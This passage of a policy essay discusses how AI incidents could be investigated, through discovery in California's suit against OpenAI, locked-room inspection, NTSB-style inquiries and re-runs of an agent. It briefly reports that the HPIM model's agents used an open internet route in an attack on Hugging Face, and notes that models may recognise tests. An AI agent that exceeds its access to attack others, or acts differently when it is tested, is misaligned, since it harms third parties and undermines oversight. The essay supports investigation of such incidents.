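The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to supply materials on request, which could include code, training data and weights. However, the programme would test advanced systems before deployment rather than investigate incidents afterwards.

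### What the suit against OpenAI could reach

An American court may now be a more promising route to HPIM than any American regulator. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

In discovery, the stage of a civil case when each side obtains evidence from the other, a party can request documents and question witnesses under oath. Federal and California rules also let a party "test or sample" electronically stored information, in those words or nearly the same ones. California could argue that this covers restarting agents from OpenAI's transcripts. It could also seek the training records and the records from dates that were outside the scope of the summer investigation.

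OpenAI could reply that the transcripts are enough, or that running HPIM is too dangerous and expensive. A judge would weigh the value of the evidence against the burden of producing it, and might start with a narrower order, such as a re-run by OpenAI's staff while the state's expert watches. Parties to a lawsuit generally have to preserve relevant evidence, so OpenAI would take a considerable legal risk if it deleted HPIM's weights in the meantime.

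The public might learn little even from a successful request, because courts often keep trade secrets under seal and a settlement could end the case before anyone runs the model.

### Code and training data in locked rooms

Courts already have a procedure for inspecting evidence that a company wants to keep under its control. The federal court for Northern California publishes a model order for patent cases involving source code. Under the order, the owner puts the code in a secured room, on a secured computer that isn't connected to the internet or to other machines. The other side's lawyers and approved experts can read the code there but can't copy it, except for limited portions printed for use in the case.

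In 2024, authors who sued OpenAI over copyright agreed to a similar arrangement for its training data. They could inspect the data at the company's office, without phones or cameras, and take notes as long as they didn't copy the data.

In The New York Times's separate case, the newspaper's lawyers and experts searched the training data on virtual machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the newspaper's work from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the folder structure and file names, so the experts had to redo much of the work. OpenAI denied deleting evidence and blamed a configuration change that the newspaper had requested. Either way, investigators who work on a host's machine need a backup that the host can't alter.

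The same litigation shows that courts can compel preservation on a very large scale. In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order overrode the usual 30-day deletion period, so OpenAI kept conversations that many users with no connection to the case had expected it to delete. The obligation ended that September.

This precedent suits a model less well than it suits source code. An expert can read source code on an isolated laptop but has to run a model to make sense of its weights. The limit on printed pages has no obvious equivalent, because the length of a result doesn't reliably indicate how much of the model it reveals. The order would therefore need to require the filters and containment of a secure access programme as well as a locked room.

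A lawsuit also has a different purpose, which is to decide whether the company is liable. Each side's experts look for evidence that helps their client. A court could find OpenAI negligent for leaving a route to the internet open without establishing why HPIM's agents used it.

### An investigator that controls the findings

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to prevent the next one, not to decide who should pay. It needs the manufacturer's knowledge, so it lets companies take part under its own rules:

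1. The investigator in charge admits organisations as parties if their staff, products or activities were involved and they can supply technical specialists. Lawyers and representatives of insurers or claimants can't take these places.
2. The specialists join NTSB-led groups that collect the facts, for instance about engines or flight recorders.
3. Parties may not release information from the investigation without the NTSB's approval.
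4. They can submit their own proposed findings, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis and its board votes on the probable cause.

OpenAI, by contrast, hosted the investigators, set the dates and could redact the report. The NTSB can remove a company from an investigation for breaking its rules. In 2018 it revoked Tesla's party status after the company published details about a fatal crash in California, although Tesla said it had withdrawn by choice. The NTSB could continue without Tesla's voluntary cooperation because it can issue subpoenas.

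The NTSB has also re-simulated accidents with a manufacturer's equipment. After US Airways Flight 1549 lost power in both engines and came down in the Hudson River in 2009, the NTSB arranged tests in an Airbus engineering simulator in France. Pilots who immediately turned back reached a runway in eight of 15 usable runs. The aircraft crashed in a run that included a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and deciding what to do. The simulator pilots knew what was coming, much as an AI model may recognise a test, so the eight successes are weak evidence about the choice the real crew faced.

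A re-run can be better for AI than for aviation in one respect, because an investigator can restart the same model from the same point as often as the budget allows. The NTSB could not put the original crew back in the cockpit with no memory of the flight.

In most other respects, aviation accidents are easier to investigate than AI incidents. Regulators certify aircraft designs, so detailed records exist before an accident, and the law specifies what flight recorders must store. A wrecked engine, unlike an AI model, can't be copied and used to attack other companies. Engineers largely agree on how to establish that a bolt failed, but they have no comparable standard for deciding whether an agent had identified a database as live.

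When the NTSB investigated a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, no commercial tool could read the car's data, so the agency had to rely on Tesla's proprietary software to convert it. An agency's control over the findings is less useful when only the company under investigation can decode the evidence.

### For and against compulsory access

Voluntary programmes depend on the cooperation of the developer, which has the most to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic invited outsiders, but a developer with a worse record or a less convincing explanation could refuse. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that outside investigators need the provider's cooperation to get any evidence beyond inputs and outputs, and that providers have no standard way to disclose it. Compulsory access would also let someone other than the developer choose which questions to investigate.

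Developers reasonably fear that a regulator's expert will pass their trade secrets to a competitor. The EU's rules require experts to keep what they learn confidential, and require the Commission to check their security arrangements before appointing them. This protects developers better than an informal visit would, but the secrecy means the public may learn only the conclusion.

*Security.* The controls can be the same as in a voluntary programme, but if several governments use legal powers to demand the weights of the same model, each copy becomes another target. A law can avoid this by giving investigators the right to run the model on the developer's machines instead of the right to hold a copy of it.

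American companies can't invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination to withhold their records, although their employees can invoke it for themselves. EU case law lets a company refuse answers that would amount to admitting an infringement, but generally not refuse to produce existing documents. A re-run creates new evidence, so it isn't clearly an admission or an existing document. It still looks more like testing a company's product than forcing a confession, because the agent's behaviour in a re-run isn't testimony by the company.

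Few people outside the developers can do this work, and the EU's rules may make them harder to appoint. The Commission must take into account whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. METR has investigated or evaluated models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so its experience counts partly against it. The rule doesn't exclude such experts automatically, and treating it as a ban would be a mistake. A panel with one experienced evaluator and several people from universities or national institutes seems better than a team of independent beginners.

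The most serious objection is that these laws could discourage disclosure. Anthropic found its incidents by voluntarily searching old transcripts. If each discovery brings an inspection and a lawsuit, a company's lawyers may advise it to search less and delete logs sooner. Other developers will have noticed that California sued OpenAI less than four months after the company disclosed the attack.

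According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a claimant can still use the facts in the report. American law goes further for transport accidents by barring the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages, though the underlying facts can still be used as evidence. The same rule for AI would protect candid analysis, but the company would still face the consequences of what its agent did.

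It would do nothing about companies that stop looking for incidents or keep fewer logs. A duty to preserve evidence could address the loss of logs, and most objections to compulsory access hardly apply to it. Keeping a model version and one incident's records reveals nothing to a competitor and needs few outside experts. Customers' privacy is a concern, but an order limited to a single incident would affect far fewer people than the order that covered ChatGPT. Legislators could require developers to preserve the model version, transcript and environment as soon as they report an incident, and let an authority decide later whether anyone needs to re-simulate it.
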